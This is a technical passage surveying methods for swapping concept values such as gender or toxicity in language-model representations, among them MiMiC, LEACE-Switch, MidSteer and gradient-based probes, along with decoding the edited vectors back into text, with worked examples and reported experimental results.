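The mean shift and MiMiC change only texts that have the source value, so whoever applies them has to know which texts those are. An auditor can get this from a labelled dataset, but a deployed classifier or text generator has no labels, so somebody has to guess each text's value.

For biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict gender from the representation. It was correct for 96.8% of the biographies in their development set, and they applied the map to the biographies that the network assigned to the source value. During text generation, they instead applied the map to any vector closer to the source mean than to the target mean. They report that this simpler rule worked better there than classifiers did.

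Wrong guesses weaken the guarantees. In the example, the nearest-mean rule treats every text with a negative first coordinate as a source text. If both groups are normally distributed, it misses 16% of the source texts and wrongly shifts 16% of the target texts. The mean is then 0.68 for the source group and 1.32 for the target group, so a linear probe can still partly separate them.

One way to avoid the problem is to apply the map to everything. Singh and colleagues tried this with toxicity in GPT-2 large and measured the damage by the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts the text less well. The unedited model's perplexity was 22.6.

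| Map | Applied to | Share of completions labelled toxic | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | vectors nearer the toxic mean | 0.16 | 22.7 |
| Mean shift | all vectors | 0.11 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC | vectors nearer the toxic mean | 0.09 | 24.2 |
| MiMiC | all vectors | 0.03 | 54.0 |

The mean shift moves a harmless vector a fixed distance too far, apparently without disrupting the model. MiMiC also distorts the shape of the harmless vectors' distribution. In the two-dimensional example, it would raise the target group's variance in the second dimension from 4 to 16.

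The regression swap can be computed without a source label, because its formula uses only the perpendicular part and the target value. But it also moves texts that are already in the target group. For example, it would move a target text at (2, 3) to (1, 3), so a label is still useful for deciding which texts to leave unedited.

### Estimating a covariance from too few texts

The mean of a BERT vector consists of 768 numbers, but its covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. MiMiC also requires both covariance matrices to have full rank, which an estimate can't have if there are fewer texts than coordinates. A group can easily have too few texts when one fits a separate map for each profession so that the swap leaves professions unchanged. *Bias in Bios* originally contained 1,406 rappers, so the smaller of the two gender groups has at most 703 members, fewer than the 768 coordinates.

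The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance so that the formula can be computed. Avitan and colleagues used $10^{-5}$. The resulting map can still work badly on new texts. Suppose there are too few source texts to show any variation in some direction, while the target texts have a variance of 0.01 there. With $10^{-5}$ added to both, MiMiC stretches that direction by a factor of about 32, so a new source text that differs from the others in that direction could land far from any real text. A larger constant limits the stretching but makes the map match the covariances less closely.

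Another remedy is to reduce the number of coordinates first. Singh and colleagues reduced their Llama 2 vectors to 768 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This suits a classifier trained on the reduced vectors, but putting an edited vector back into the language model also requires deciding what to do with the discarded directions.

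A swap can also ignore correlations between coordinates. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes two methods, AcT and LinEAS, that fit a separate one-dimensional affine map to each coordinate. For 768 coordinates, this takes 1,536 numbers and no matrix square roots. In the two-dimensional example, matching each coordinate's mean and variance gives the same result as MiMiC because the coordinates are uncorrelated. In real representations, coordinates are usually correlated, and these maps can't correct a difference between the two groups in how the coordinates vary together.

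### Whole texts and single tokens

A map fitted on one kind of vector may not work on another. For the toxicity experiment, Singh and colleagues fitted their maps on the last token of complete sentences, since in GPT-2 only that token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. They then applied the maps at every step of generation, often mid-sentence. They suggest this mismatch may be one reason their results fell short of the best existing methods. *SAKE* avoids the mismatch by both fitting and applying its map at the last token of the prompt.

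Averaging vectors over tokens raises a similar problem. It smooths out differences between tokens within a text, so the covariance of the averaged vectors mostly reflects differences between texts. A safe rule is to fit the map on vectors computed exactly as they will be when the map is used, with the same layer, token position and averaging.

### Maps that bend

In recent work, Abdullaev and colleagues replace the single affine map with a nonlinear one, which could handle the scientific journals and fan sites that MiMiC fails on. They divide each group into clusters and use optimal transport to decide how much of each source cluster should go to each target cluster. For each source cluster, they calculate the displacement from its centre to the average of the target centres it is sent to. They then move each text by a weighted average of these displacements, giving more weight to clusters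 closer to the text.

The source group in the example can be split into an upper and a lower half, with centres at about (−1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8), and paired with target clusters at (1, 2) and (1, −2). The displacements are then (2, 1.2) and (2, −1.2). Applying only the upper displacement moves the text at (−1.5, 1) to (0.5, 2.2). Averaging the two with equal weight moves it to (0.5, 1), as the mean shift does.

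That coincidence follows from a general result. Makarov (2026) proves in *One Vector or Many?* that the average of the displacements, weighted by cluster size, always equals the difference between the group means. This holds for any pairing of the clusters, because the average starting point is the source mean and the average destination is the target mean. A clustered map can therefore differ from the mean shift only for texts whose weights differ from the cluster sizes.

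Makarov compared the method, at its usual settings, with adding the mean difference at every layer, using two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, at two strengths. The two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. A version fitted on individual tokens, with 32 clusters and weights that favour the nearest ones, did better at three times the normal strength. It left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. But a nearly constant map built from the same clusters also left 14–30% less, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from treating tokens differently. These results also concern steering more than swapping, because they use three times the normal strength.

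Abdullaev and colleagues' theory would allow a full MiMiC map between each pair of clusters, but they use only shifts because covariances estimated from the few texts in a cluster are too noisy.

Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, train a neural network to move vectors taken from wordy reasoning to where vectors from concise reasoning lie. They pair source vectors with target vectors, pick points on the straight lines between them, and train the network to predict the direction of travel at each point. To edit a new vector, they move it in small steps along the predicted directions. Across three models and three measures of distance, the edited vectors were on average 5.4 times closer to the target group than with a mean shift.

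That comparison doesn't include MiMiC. One of the three measures, the Fréchet distance, normally compares only means and covariances, so a well-estimated MiMiC map should bring it close to zero by construction. Li and colleagues also took the vectors for the comparison from the same set of mathematics problems they used to train the network, so the comparison may overstate how well the network performs.

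The network is much harder to fit than a formula. For a model with 32 billion parameters, training took up to a day on one GPU. A few coordinates had such extreme values that, with ordinary scaling, editing the smallest model cut its score on a mathematics test from 66.6% to 0.4%. Li and colleagues fixed this by scaling with medians and quartiles and by using a loss less sensitive to outliers. Some vectors also got stuck where the two groups overlap, because training on nearby pairs makes the network learn small moves. To fix this, they added an extra push computed from each group's mean and variances, ignoring correlations.

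A map that fits the target group more closely can be a worse swap. Suppose the second coordinate of every target text is either 2 or −2. Of the maps that match the target group exactly, the one that moves the source texts the least overall would change one text's second coordinate from 0.1 to 2 and another's from −0.1 to −2. Two almost identical texts would then get very different counterparts, whereas if a person changed only the pronouns in both, the results would still be almost identical.

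Nonlinear maps can also go further wrong on texts unlike those used to fit them. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) criticises earlier methods that adapt to the input for not checking whether the data support steering that input. The mean shift, MiMiC and the regression swap don't check this either. A simple precaution is to measure a text's distance from the source mean, relative to the group's spread, and leave the text out if it is further away than nearly all the texts used to fit the map.

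## Computing a swap by reflection or by pushing past a classifier

The mean shift and MiMiC need a label for every text. Other swaps use a direction in the representation space, or a trained probe, to move each text's representation across the boundary between the concept's two values. Several of these apply the same formula to every text and need no labels when the swap is made.

### Reflection

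Let $s$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the difference between the group means, and suppose that the data have mean zero. The number $s^\top h$ then measures how far a representation lies along the concept direction. Subtracting that part once erases the concept, and subtracting it twice swaps it:

$$\text{erase: } h - (s^\top h)\,s, \qquad \text{swap: } h - 2(s^\top h)\,s.$$

In the two-dimensional example, the source group has mean (−1, 0) and the target group has mean (1, 0), so $s = (1, 0)$. The text at (−1.5, 1) has a component of −1.5 along $s$. Subtracting that component once moves the text to (0, 1), and subtracting it twice reflects the text to (1.5, 1). A second reflection would return it to (−1.5, 1).

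The mean shift moved the same text to (0.5, 1). Reflection is the better choice if the first coordinate mostly counts gendered words, since a biography with many uses of "he" should become one with many uses of "she". But reflection also changes the vectors more, with a mean squared change of 8 in the source group, compared with 4 for the mean shift and 5 for MiMiC.

It is easy to forget to scale $s$ to length 1 or to center the data. If $s$ is the raw mean difference (2, 0), the formula sends the text to (10.5, 1). If every first coordinate were 10 higher, the text would start at 8.5 and land at −8.5, far from both groups. Subtracting the overall mean before the reflection and adding it back afterwards prevents the second mistake.

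### AlterRep

AlterRep, the 2021 method of Ravfogel and colleagues, uses several directions instead of one. It takes them from the successive probes of INLP, whose directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are perpendicular to each other. If each has length 1, a representation splits into a part $h_N$ that none of the probes reads and one part along each direction. AlterRep keeps $h_N$ and puts all the other parts on the side of the requested value:

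$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i^\top h|\, w_i, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i^\top h|\, w_i.$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, the score of probe $i$ on $h^{+}$ is $\alpha\,|w_i^\top h|$. That score is positive unless the original score was zero, so every INLP probe now predicts the positive value.

With one direction and $\alpha = 1$, AlterRep moves the example text to (1.5, 1), as reflection does. But it doesn't move a text at (0.3, 1), which is already on the target side. If the source group follows a normal distribution, about 16% of it is on that side. In the first coordinate, the swapped source group then has a mean of 1.17 and a variance of 0.64, while the target group's mean and variance are both 1. So AlterRep doesn't match the target group's statistics even in this simple case.

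Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and $\alpha = 4$. In the example, $\alpha = 4$ moves the text to (6, 1) and the source group's mean to 4.67, so the edit is more steering than a swap. The researchers got similar results with other strengths, but at $\alpha = 8$, and slightly at 6, BERT also made more errors on control sentences that the edit should not have affected, perhaps because the edited vectors no longer resembled real ones. Using too few directions may miss part of the concept, while later rounds find directions only weakly associated with it, and 768 rounds would cover BERT's whole space.

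The guarantee assumes that each probe's boundary passes through the origin. If an offset puts a probe's boundary at 3, a text at 1 is on the source side, but the formula with $\alpha = 1$ leaves it there because 1 is positive. Vectors close to a boundary are also a problem, since a text at −0.01 moves only to 0.04 even with $\alpha = 4$.

The direction may also be somewhat arbitrary. A commenter on *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if one flat boundary separates two groups almost perfectly, many others usually do too. The boundary a classifier learns depends mostly on a few borderline cases, while the difference between the group means depends on all the texts.

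### LEACE-Switch

The two-way swap of Gaintseva and colleagues reverses the covariance that LEACE sets to zero, again with the smallest possible change:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert AH + b - H\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(AH+b,\,C) = -\mathrm{Cov}(H,\,C).$$

Their solution, LEACE-Switch, is the LEACE formula with a factor of 2:

$$r(h) = h - 2\,W^{+} Q\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[H]).$$

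We can write $A = I + M$, where $M$ is the change. Erasure requires $M\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,C) = -\mathrm{Cov}(H,C)$, and the swap requires $M\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,C) = -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,C)$. Doubling any $M$ that erases therefore gives one that swaps, and halving any $M$ that swaps gives one that erases. Doubling $M$ also multiplies the mean squared change to the representation by exactly 4, so the $M$ that swaps with the smallest such change is twice the $M$ that erases with the smallest.

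For two concept values, let $d$ be the difference between the group means, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the whole dataset and $\mu$ its mean. If $\Sigma$ has full rank, the formula becomes

$$r(h) = h - 2\,\frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d.$$

When the data are standardised, so that $\mu = 0$ and $\Sigma = I$, the fraction measures the text's position along $d$, and the formula becomes plain reflection with $s = d/\lVert d\rVert$. LEACE-Switch also gives (1.5, 1) in the two-dimensional example, even though the variances are not 1, because the coordinates are uncorrelated and $d$ lies along one of them.

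The methods differ when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the first coordinate tends to rise by 0.25 for each unit of the second, which measures how technical the wording is. A text with a second coordinate of 1 then has an expected first coordinate of 0.25. The example text, at (−1.5, 1), is 1.75 below that, and LEACE-Switch moves it to 1.75 above, at (2, 1). Plain reflection ignores the correlation and still gives (1.5, 1).

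AlterRep makes a different error here. A good linear probe corrects for the correlation by scoring the first coordinate minus 0.25 times the second, so its weight vector is proportional to (1, −0.25). With that single direction and $\alpha = 1$, AlterRep moves the text to about (1.8, 0.2), which makes it much less technical even though the two groups don't differ in average technicality. A probe's weights give the best direction for reading a concept from a vector, which can differ from the best direction for changing that concept.

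LEACE-Switch consists of a matrix and a shift, so an engineer can merge it into the weights of a linear layer once, and the model then runs as fast as before. AlterRep can't be merged this way because it has to check the sign of each probe's score for each vector.

### Groups of unequal size

Reversing the covariance doesn't guarantee that each group lands where the other one was. Let group 1 make up a share $p$ of the data, and let $d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. The overall mean is

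$$\mu = (1-p)\mu_0 + p\mu_1 = \mu_0 + p\,d.$$

LEACE-Switch leaves $\mu$ in place and reverses any offset from it that is parallel to $d$. The mean of group 0 is at $\mu - p\,d$, so it moves to $\mu + p\,d$:

$$r(\mu_0) = \mu_0 + 2p\,d, \qquad \mu_1 - r(\mu_0) = (1-2p)\,d.$$

The miss is zero only if the groups are the same size. With $p = 0.2$, the mean of group 0 moves only 0.4 of the distance to the mean of group 1, while the mean of group 1 moves 1.6 times that distance and overshoots. In the example, if target texts made up a fifth of the data, the source mean would move from −1 to −0.2 and the target mean from 1 to −2.2. The text at (−1.5, 1) would move to (0.3, 1) instead of (1.5, 1).

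Real data can be more imbalanced than that. In the *Bias in Bios* test data, 14.6% of surgeons are women, so LEACE-Switch would move the men's mean only 29% of the way to the women's.

The shift $b$ causes the miss. Covariance doesn't depend on $b$, so minimizing the change means choosing the $b$ that keeps the overall mean where it was. To avoid the miss, one can give both groups equal total weight when estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, or reflect about the midpoint between the two group means. Either fix puts each group's mean exactly on the other's, but changes the data more on average than the original solution.

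When a concept has more than two values, the constraint sends each group's mean to the point opposite it across the overall mean, where there may be no group. For example, a restaurant review's positive food rating would not reliably become negative or unknown.

### MidSteer

LEACE-Switch assumes that every text has one of the two concept values and that the swap should run in both directions. Neither assumption suits a request such as "turn horses into motorcycles", since most texts are about neither horses nor motorcycles, and texts about motorcycles should stay unchanged. For such cases, Gaintseva and colleagues propose MidSteer ("Minimal Disturbance concept Steering").

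Let $Z_1$ be 1 for texts about the source concept and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_2$ do the same for the target concept. MidSteer makes the smallest change that gives the source concept the covariance that the target concept had:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert AH + b - H\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(AH+b,\,Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(H,\,Z_2).$$

With $\sigma_i = W\,\mathrm{Cov}(H, Z_i)$, the solution for one pair of concepts is

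$$f(h) = h + \beta\; W^{+}(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1)\,\frac{\sigma_1^\top W(h - \mathbb{E}[H])}{\lVert\sigma_1\rVert^2},$$

where $\beta = 1$ gives the exact solution and larger values exaggerate it. The fraction measures how much of the source concept the text contains. MidSteer removes that amount and adds the same amount of the target concept.

Suppose that in a centred and whitened space, horses differ from the average text along the first coordinate and motorcycles differ by as much along the second. MidSteer sends a point $(x, y)$ to $(0, x+y)$. A horse text at (2, 0) moves to (0, 2), and a motorcycle text at (0, 2) doesn't move. Reflection exchanges the coordinates, so it also turns the motorcycle text into a horse text. A text about cows might lie slightly along the horse direction, say at (0.5, 0). With $\beta = 1$ it moves to (0, 0.5), but with $\beta = 5$ it moves to (−2, 2.5), which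 is further along the motorcycle direction than the motorcycle text.

MidSteer is the same as LEACE if no text has the target concept, and the same as LEACE-Switch if every text has exactly one of the two concepts. For biographies labelled only female or male, MidSteer therefore adds nothing to LEACE-Switch unless the data also include texts with neither label.

Unequal groups also cause a problem for MidSteer. If the source and target concepts have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the data, the source mean moves to $\mu + (p_2/p_1)(\mu_2 - \mu)$, where $\mu_2$ is the target mean. It reaches $\mu_2$ only if the concepts are equally common, so the sample should contain equal numbers of texts about each.

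Gaintseva and colleagues tested the methods on SDXL, a text-to-image model. They inserted the concept into 80 prompts such as "a drawing of a {}" and generated ten images per prompt. The scores below measure how well the images match a word. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between edited and unedited images of cows. A higher FID means a larger unwanted change.

| Edit | Horse prompts: match to "horse" | Horse prompts: match to "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompts: match to "motorcycle" | Change to cow images |
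|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| Plain reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turn horses into motorcycles about equally well. LEACE-Switch and MidSteer change cows less, almost entirely because both use whitening. Only MidSteer leaves motorcycles alone. The other two change them because they are designed to exchange the concepts, but someone who knew which prompts mentioned motorcycles could avoid this by not editing those prompts. None of these comparisons includes MiMiC.

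The theoretically exact setting, $\beta = 1$, had almost no effect on language models. GPT-4o-mini still rated Llama-2-7B's answers to prompts about horses 9.7 out of 10 for horses and 0.1 for motorcycles. The theorem covers only the covariance at the edited layer, not the text the model then generates. With $\beta = 3$, MidSteer scored 0.1 for horses and 9.5 for motorcycles, while LEACE-Switch scored 1.9 and 7.5. Under MidSteer, Qwen 2.5 wrote a story in which the plains were home to "a community of motorcycles and cars".

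High strengths affected related concepts, as the cow example suggests. When the researchers turned chihuahuas into muffins with $\beta = 5$, "dog" answers for dogs in general fell from 9.7 to 3.7, and "muffin" answers rose from 0 to 3.1. LEACE-Switch kept the "dog" answers at 9.2, but it also produced fewer "muffin" answers for chihuahuas.

The evidence is weaker for abstract concepts. In a swap from toxicity to helpfulness, MidSteer with $\beta = 5$ lowered Llama-2's toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346. Helpfulness stayed at 0.117, so the edit reduced toxicity without measurably adding helpfulness. On Qwen 2.5, MidSteer's lowest toxicity score over five strengths was 0.245, no better than LEACE-Switch's 0.244. For a swap from violence to peace in SDXL, the violence score in the paper's main results is 6.0 after MidSteer and 20.8 after plain reflection,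 but the appendix reports 52.8 and 51.9 on what it describes as the same kind of score. In both sets of results, MidSteer produced more peaceful images than LEACE-Switch.

Fitting the map is fast. Computing the covariance of the whole dataset took under half an hour for a 14-billion-parameter model with 50,000 prompts, and about 5,000 prompts were enough for stable results on Llama-2. Each new pair of concepts then takes about a minute.

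### Pushing a vector past a probe

Unlike all the methods so far, a gradient-based swap doesn't assume that the concept occupies fixed directions. It trains a probe, usually a small neural network, then keeps the probe's weights fixed and changes the representation until the probe predicts the target value.

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) applied this to sentence structure. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling", the blank can be "was" or "were", depending on whether the woman saw only the boy or both. Their probes predicted how far apart words are in the sentence's parse tree, the diagram of its grammatical structure. They changed the representation in small steps, following the gradient to reduce the probe's error for the other tree, and stopped when 5,000 steps in a row had brought no improvement. An advantage of this approach is that the target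 can be anything a probe can output, including a whole tree.

Later versions keep the vector close to its starting point. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, allow no coordinate to change by more than a radius $\epsilon$. The simplest of their three methods, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

$$h' = h - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_h L(g(h),\,c')\right),$$

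where $g$ is the probe and $L$ is its loss, which is low when it predicts the target value $c'$. Projected gradient descent takes 40 smaller steps and, after each one, pulls back any coordinate that has left the allowed range. AutoAttack combines several such searches. The formulas printed in the paper add the gradient, which works if the label in the loss is the source value. With the target value, as here, one has to subtract it.

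The sign step moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$, however small the probe's weight on it. Suppose a linear probe in the two-dimensional example has weights (2, 0.1). A step with $\epsilon = 1.6$ moves the text at (−1.5, 1) past the boundary to (0.1, 2.6). The wording becomes much more technical because of a weight of 0.1, which could easily be noise.

All three search methods come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier wrong. Small changes can add up in a space with many dimensions. If a linear probe for BERT vectors has 768 weights of size 0.05, changing each coordinate by 0.112 can raise its score by 4.3, enough to take a logistic probe from 10% confidence in the target value to about 90%. The probe has learned only from real vectors, so its prediction may be unreliable for a vector unlike any of them. Following the gradient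 leads to a nearby point where the prediction changes, but the vectors of texts with the target value may be elsewhere.

Tucker and colleagues reply that their aim differs from an attacker's. They choose sentences with two valid readings and check whether the language model's predictions change along with the probe's. Both changed in a BERT model trained to fill in blanks. In one trained to answer questions, the probe's predictions changed as intended, but the model's answers hardly changed. Either the second model doesn't use sentence structure, or the edit changed something that only the probe uses.

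The second possibility is realistic because models store information more than once. If a vector contains two identical copies of the concept, the probe may learn to use one copy while the model uses the other. A gradient-based swap then changes only the probe's copy, so the probe's output changes as intended but the model behaves as before. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for such duplication by splitting BERT's vectors in half and estimating how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the parse tree. In the question-answering model, the halves contained 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information) and the whole vector also contained 2.8, so almost all the information about depth in one half was also in the other.

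Their remedy is to hide a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step, so that the probe can't depend on a single copy. They hide nothing when computing the swap. In the fill-in-the-blank model, swaps computed with ordinary probes for word depth had little or no effect, but swaps computed with probes trained with 40% of the vector hidden had clear effects. Training probes this way also revealed effects in some fine-tuned models where ordinary probes had shown none, so a swap that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. However, a probe trained this way may also pick up coordinates that merely correlate with the concept, and the swap would then change those too.

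An independent probe, trained on other texts, is a useful but inconclusive check, since changes that fool one classifier often fool others trained for the same task. Canby and colleagues ran this check on BERT and also measured the damage to a second property. Gradient-based swaps did more damage than AlterRep in the last layer, but in layers 1 to 9 they better balanced changing the concept with preserving the other property.

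### The methods side by side

The table covers these swaps and those computed from group statistics. "Labels" means that the user has to know a text's concept value when applying the swap, not just when fitting it.

| Method | What it needs | What it matches | Does it treat both groups alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Both group means; labels | The target mean | No, it moves only source texts |
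| MiMiC | Both means and full-rank covariances; labels | The target mean and covariance | No, it moves only source texts |
| Regression swap | The concept direction and a regression fitted on target texts | The target mean | No, it gives every text the target value |
| Clustered shifts | Clusters in both groups and a pairing between them | The target clusters, roughly | No, it moves texts towards the target group |
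| Flow network | A neural network trained on pairs of vectors | The target distribution, roughly | No, it moves texts towards the target group |
| Plain reflection | One direction of length 1 and centred data | The reversed covariance, if the data are standardised | Yes, it exchanges them |
| AlterRep | INLP directions and a strength | The target side of every INLP boundary | No, it puts every text on the requested side |
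| LEACE-Switch | The mean and covariance of the whole dataset, and its covariance with the label | The reversed covariance; the group means only if the groups are equally large | Yes, it exchanges them |
| MidSteer | The same, with a separate label for each concept | The target concept's covariance; its mean only if the concepts are equally common | No, unless the two concepts cover all the data |
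| Gradient-based swap | A trained probe and usually a maximum distance | The probe's prediction | No, it moves each text separately to the requested value |

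## Turning a swapped representation back into text

A swapped representation is a vector, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether the lawyer it describes is still a lawyer. Decoding the vector into text, called a string counterfactual, lets people read what the edit did and gives them a text that any other model can process. A text encoder only turns text into vectors, so researchers train a second model to approximate the reverse. They call this embedding inversion because a vector that represents a whole text is usually called an embedding.

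### Guess, re-encode, correct

The standard method, vec2text, comes from research on privacy. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, wanted to know whether someone who obtained a database of text vectors could recover the texts. Their method has four steps:

1. **Guess.** A language model trained on pairs of texts and vectors writes a first guess from the target vector alone.
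2. **Re-encode.** The original encoder computes the vector of the guess.
3. **Correct.** A second language model, the corrector, takes the guess and three vectors as input (the target, the guess's own vector and the difference between them) and writes a better guess.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the guess's vector is close enough to the target, or the time is up.

If $h'$ is the target vector and $s_k$ is the guess after $k$ corrections, each correction computes

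$$s_{k+1} = \mathrm{correct}\big(h',\ \mathrm{enc}(s_k),\ h' - \mathrm{enc}(s_k),\ s_k\big).$$

The difference vector shows the direction in which the guess is wrong. If the guess contains "he" and the target vector comes from a text with "she", the difference should point roughly along the gender direction.

One of the texts that Morris and colleagues recovered says that the German painter and glass artist Nabo Gass was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but described him only as "an artist", born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second had the right profession and year, but gave the date as 18 August and the town as "Egeland". The third was correct except for a comma, and the fourth was exact. The cosine similarity between the guess's vector and the target, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.85 for the first guess and 0.99 for the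 second. A guess can therefore have a similarity of 0.99 and still get the birthday and birthplace wrong.

For Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, none of the first guesses was exactly right, but 40.6% were after 50 corrections. When the researchers also kept several candidates at each step and continued with those closest to the target, the figure rose to 92%. Longer texts are much harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder, the same procedure recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8% of texts averaging 81 tokens.

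All these vectors came from real texts, so an exact answer always existed. A swapped vector may not be the vector of any text. The loop can then only search for a text whose vector is nearby, using models trained on real vectors. Morris and colleagues found that inversion can be very sensitive to departures from real vectors. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate made the vectors only 2% worse for searching documents, but cut the inverter's BLEU score to 13% of its previous value. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, and identical texts score 100. A good swap should do less harm than random noise, because it moves a vector towards the real vectors of the target group.

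### One biography, line by line

Avitan and colleagues put an edit in the middle of this process. They encode a biography, edit the vector and invert the result:

$$s' = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}\big(f_{c\to c'}(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big).$$

The encoder is GTR-base, a model made for document search. The first-guess model was trained on 64-token Wikipedia passages and then on biographies from *Bias in Bios*. The corrector was also trained on biographies. Most biographies are longer than 64 tokens (the median is 72), so the analysis of word changes covers 14,560 biographies of up to 64 tokens, 37% of the development set.

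Training the decoder on biographies probably improves its reconstructions, but the decoder also learns what biographies usually contain. When a vector doesn't specify a detail, the decoder is likely to fill in something common. This seems to happen several times in the male-to-female swap of the Barry Wax biography, which Avitan and colleagues print at greater length in the earlier version of their paper.

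| Decoded text after MiMiC | Original | Probable source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "In 2016" | 2017–2018 | The inverter, which often alters numbers |
| "Ms. Wax" | "Barry Wax" | The swap |
| "was selected by her peers to be selected by" | "was selected to" | The swap for "her"; the inverter for the repetition |
| "Florida Super Lawyers as a Florida Super Lawyer" | "Super Lawyers" | The inverter, which has merged the state with the award |
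| "She represents clients in a variety of practice areas" | "Providing legal representation" for "a variety of different issues" | The swap for "She"; the inverter for the paraphrase |
| "labor and employment, real estate, bankruptcy, and family law" | Nothing | Unclear |
| "Barris is" | "Barry" | The inverter, just before the text breaks off |
| Nothing | "He is admitted to practice before the courts in Florida" | Unclear |

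A person making a direct swap would have changed the first name and one pronoun. The decoded text keeps the profession, the state and the award, but most of its other details are wrong.

The paper doesn't include an unedited reconstruction of this biography, but the version decoded after LEACE, the erasure method, is a rough substitute. It also has a changed date (2018) and the phrase "a variety of practice areas", so the swap probably didn't cause either. The list of practice areas is harder to judge because the LEACE text breaks off after "including". Family law is the last of four areas after MiMiC and the lawyer's whole practice after MiMiC+, which pushes further in the same direction. This suggests the edit contributed to the appearance of family law, though it's only one biography.

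### Fluent text can be wrong

Avitan and colleagues measured coherence by perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, under two models, Mistral 7B and the older GPT-2.

| Texts | Mean perplexity, Mistral 7B | Mean perplexity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Reconstructions without an edit | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| After LEACE | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| After MiMiC | 18.29 | 51.55 |
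| After MiMiC+ | 19.14 | 48.84 |

The swapped texts are about as fluent as the unedited reconstructions, so the edit did not move the vectors into regions where the decoder produces gibberish.

But the reconstructions also have lower perplexity than the originals, even though they can't be better biographies of the same people. The inverter tends to replace unusual names and phrases with common ones, which makes the text more predictable. A decoder that ignored the vector and always printed the same bland sentence about a professor could have a very low perplexity. MiMiC+ produces the most predictable texts under GPT-2, and it often restructures the sentences and adds stereotypes.

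A more direct check of the decoding is to encode the decoded text again and measure how close its vector is to the swapped one. Avitan and colleagues' inverter stops based on this distance, but they don't report it. Even with a high similarity, the text could contain wrong details, as it did for Nabo Gass.

### What human readers noticed

Five native English speakers compared original biographies with edited ones, without knowing which was which, and judged the gender of the person described. The table gives the results for each edit as numbers out of 100.

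| Edit | Original more readable | Edited more readable | Same | Edited text reads as male | As female | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, female to male | 71 | 21 | 8 | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| MiMiC, male to female | 41 | 44 | 15 | 9 | 86 | 5 |
| MiMiC+, female to male | 76 | 14 | 10 | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| MiMiC+, male to female | 41 | 46 | 13 | 9 | 88 | 3 |
| LEACE, originally female | 55 | 16 | 29 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
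| LEACE, originally male | 52 | 28 | 20 | 64 | 32 | 4 |

Avitan and colleagues conclude that only the female-to-male swaps made the texts significantly less readable. They tested whether raters preferred the original more than half the time and counted "same" votes as votes against the original, which makes a loss of quality hard to detect. After LEACE, raters who had a preference chose the original female biography 55 times out of 71, far more often than chance would explain, yet the difference was not significant in this test. Without the ties, LEACE clearly reduced readability for both genders, while the male-to-female swaps did not. The raters also agreed only modestly about readability, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

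On grammar, most votes were for "same" or close to it. Where raters had a preference, they favoured the original after every edit, by 37 votes to 6 for the female-to-male MiMiC swap and by 30 to 18 for the reverse. Raters compared the edited texts with the originals, not with unedited reconstructions, so the inverter caused some of that loss.

The swaps changed the gender that readers perceived in 82% to 88% of cases. These rates look better when compared with the ratings of the original biographies, because readers assigned up to 12% of those to the other gender. The extra push in MiMiC+ added only two percentage points in each direction, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

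After erasure, about two thirds of the texts read as male, whether the original described a woman or a man. This counts as a success for erasure, since the difference between the two LEACE rows is no larger than expected by chance, and a reader could no longer infer the original gender from the perceived one. But the texts still had a gender, because an erased vector has to decode to some text, usually one with a pronoun.

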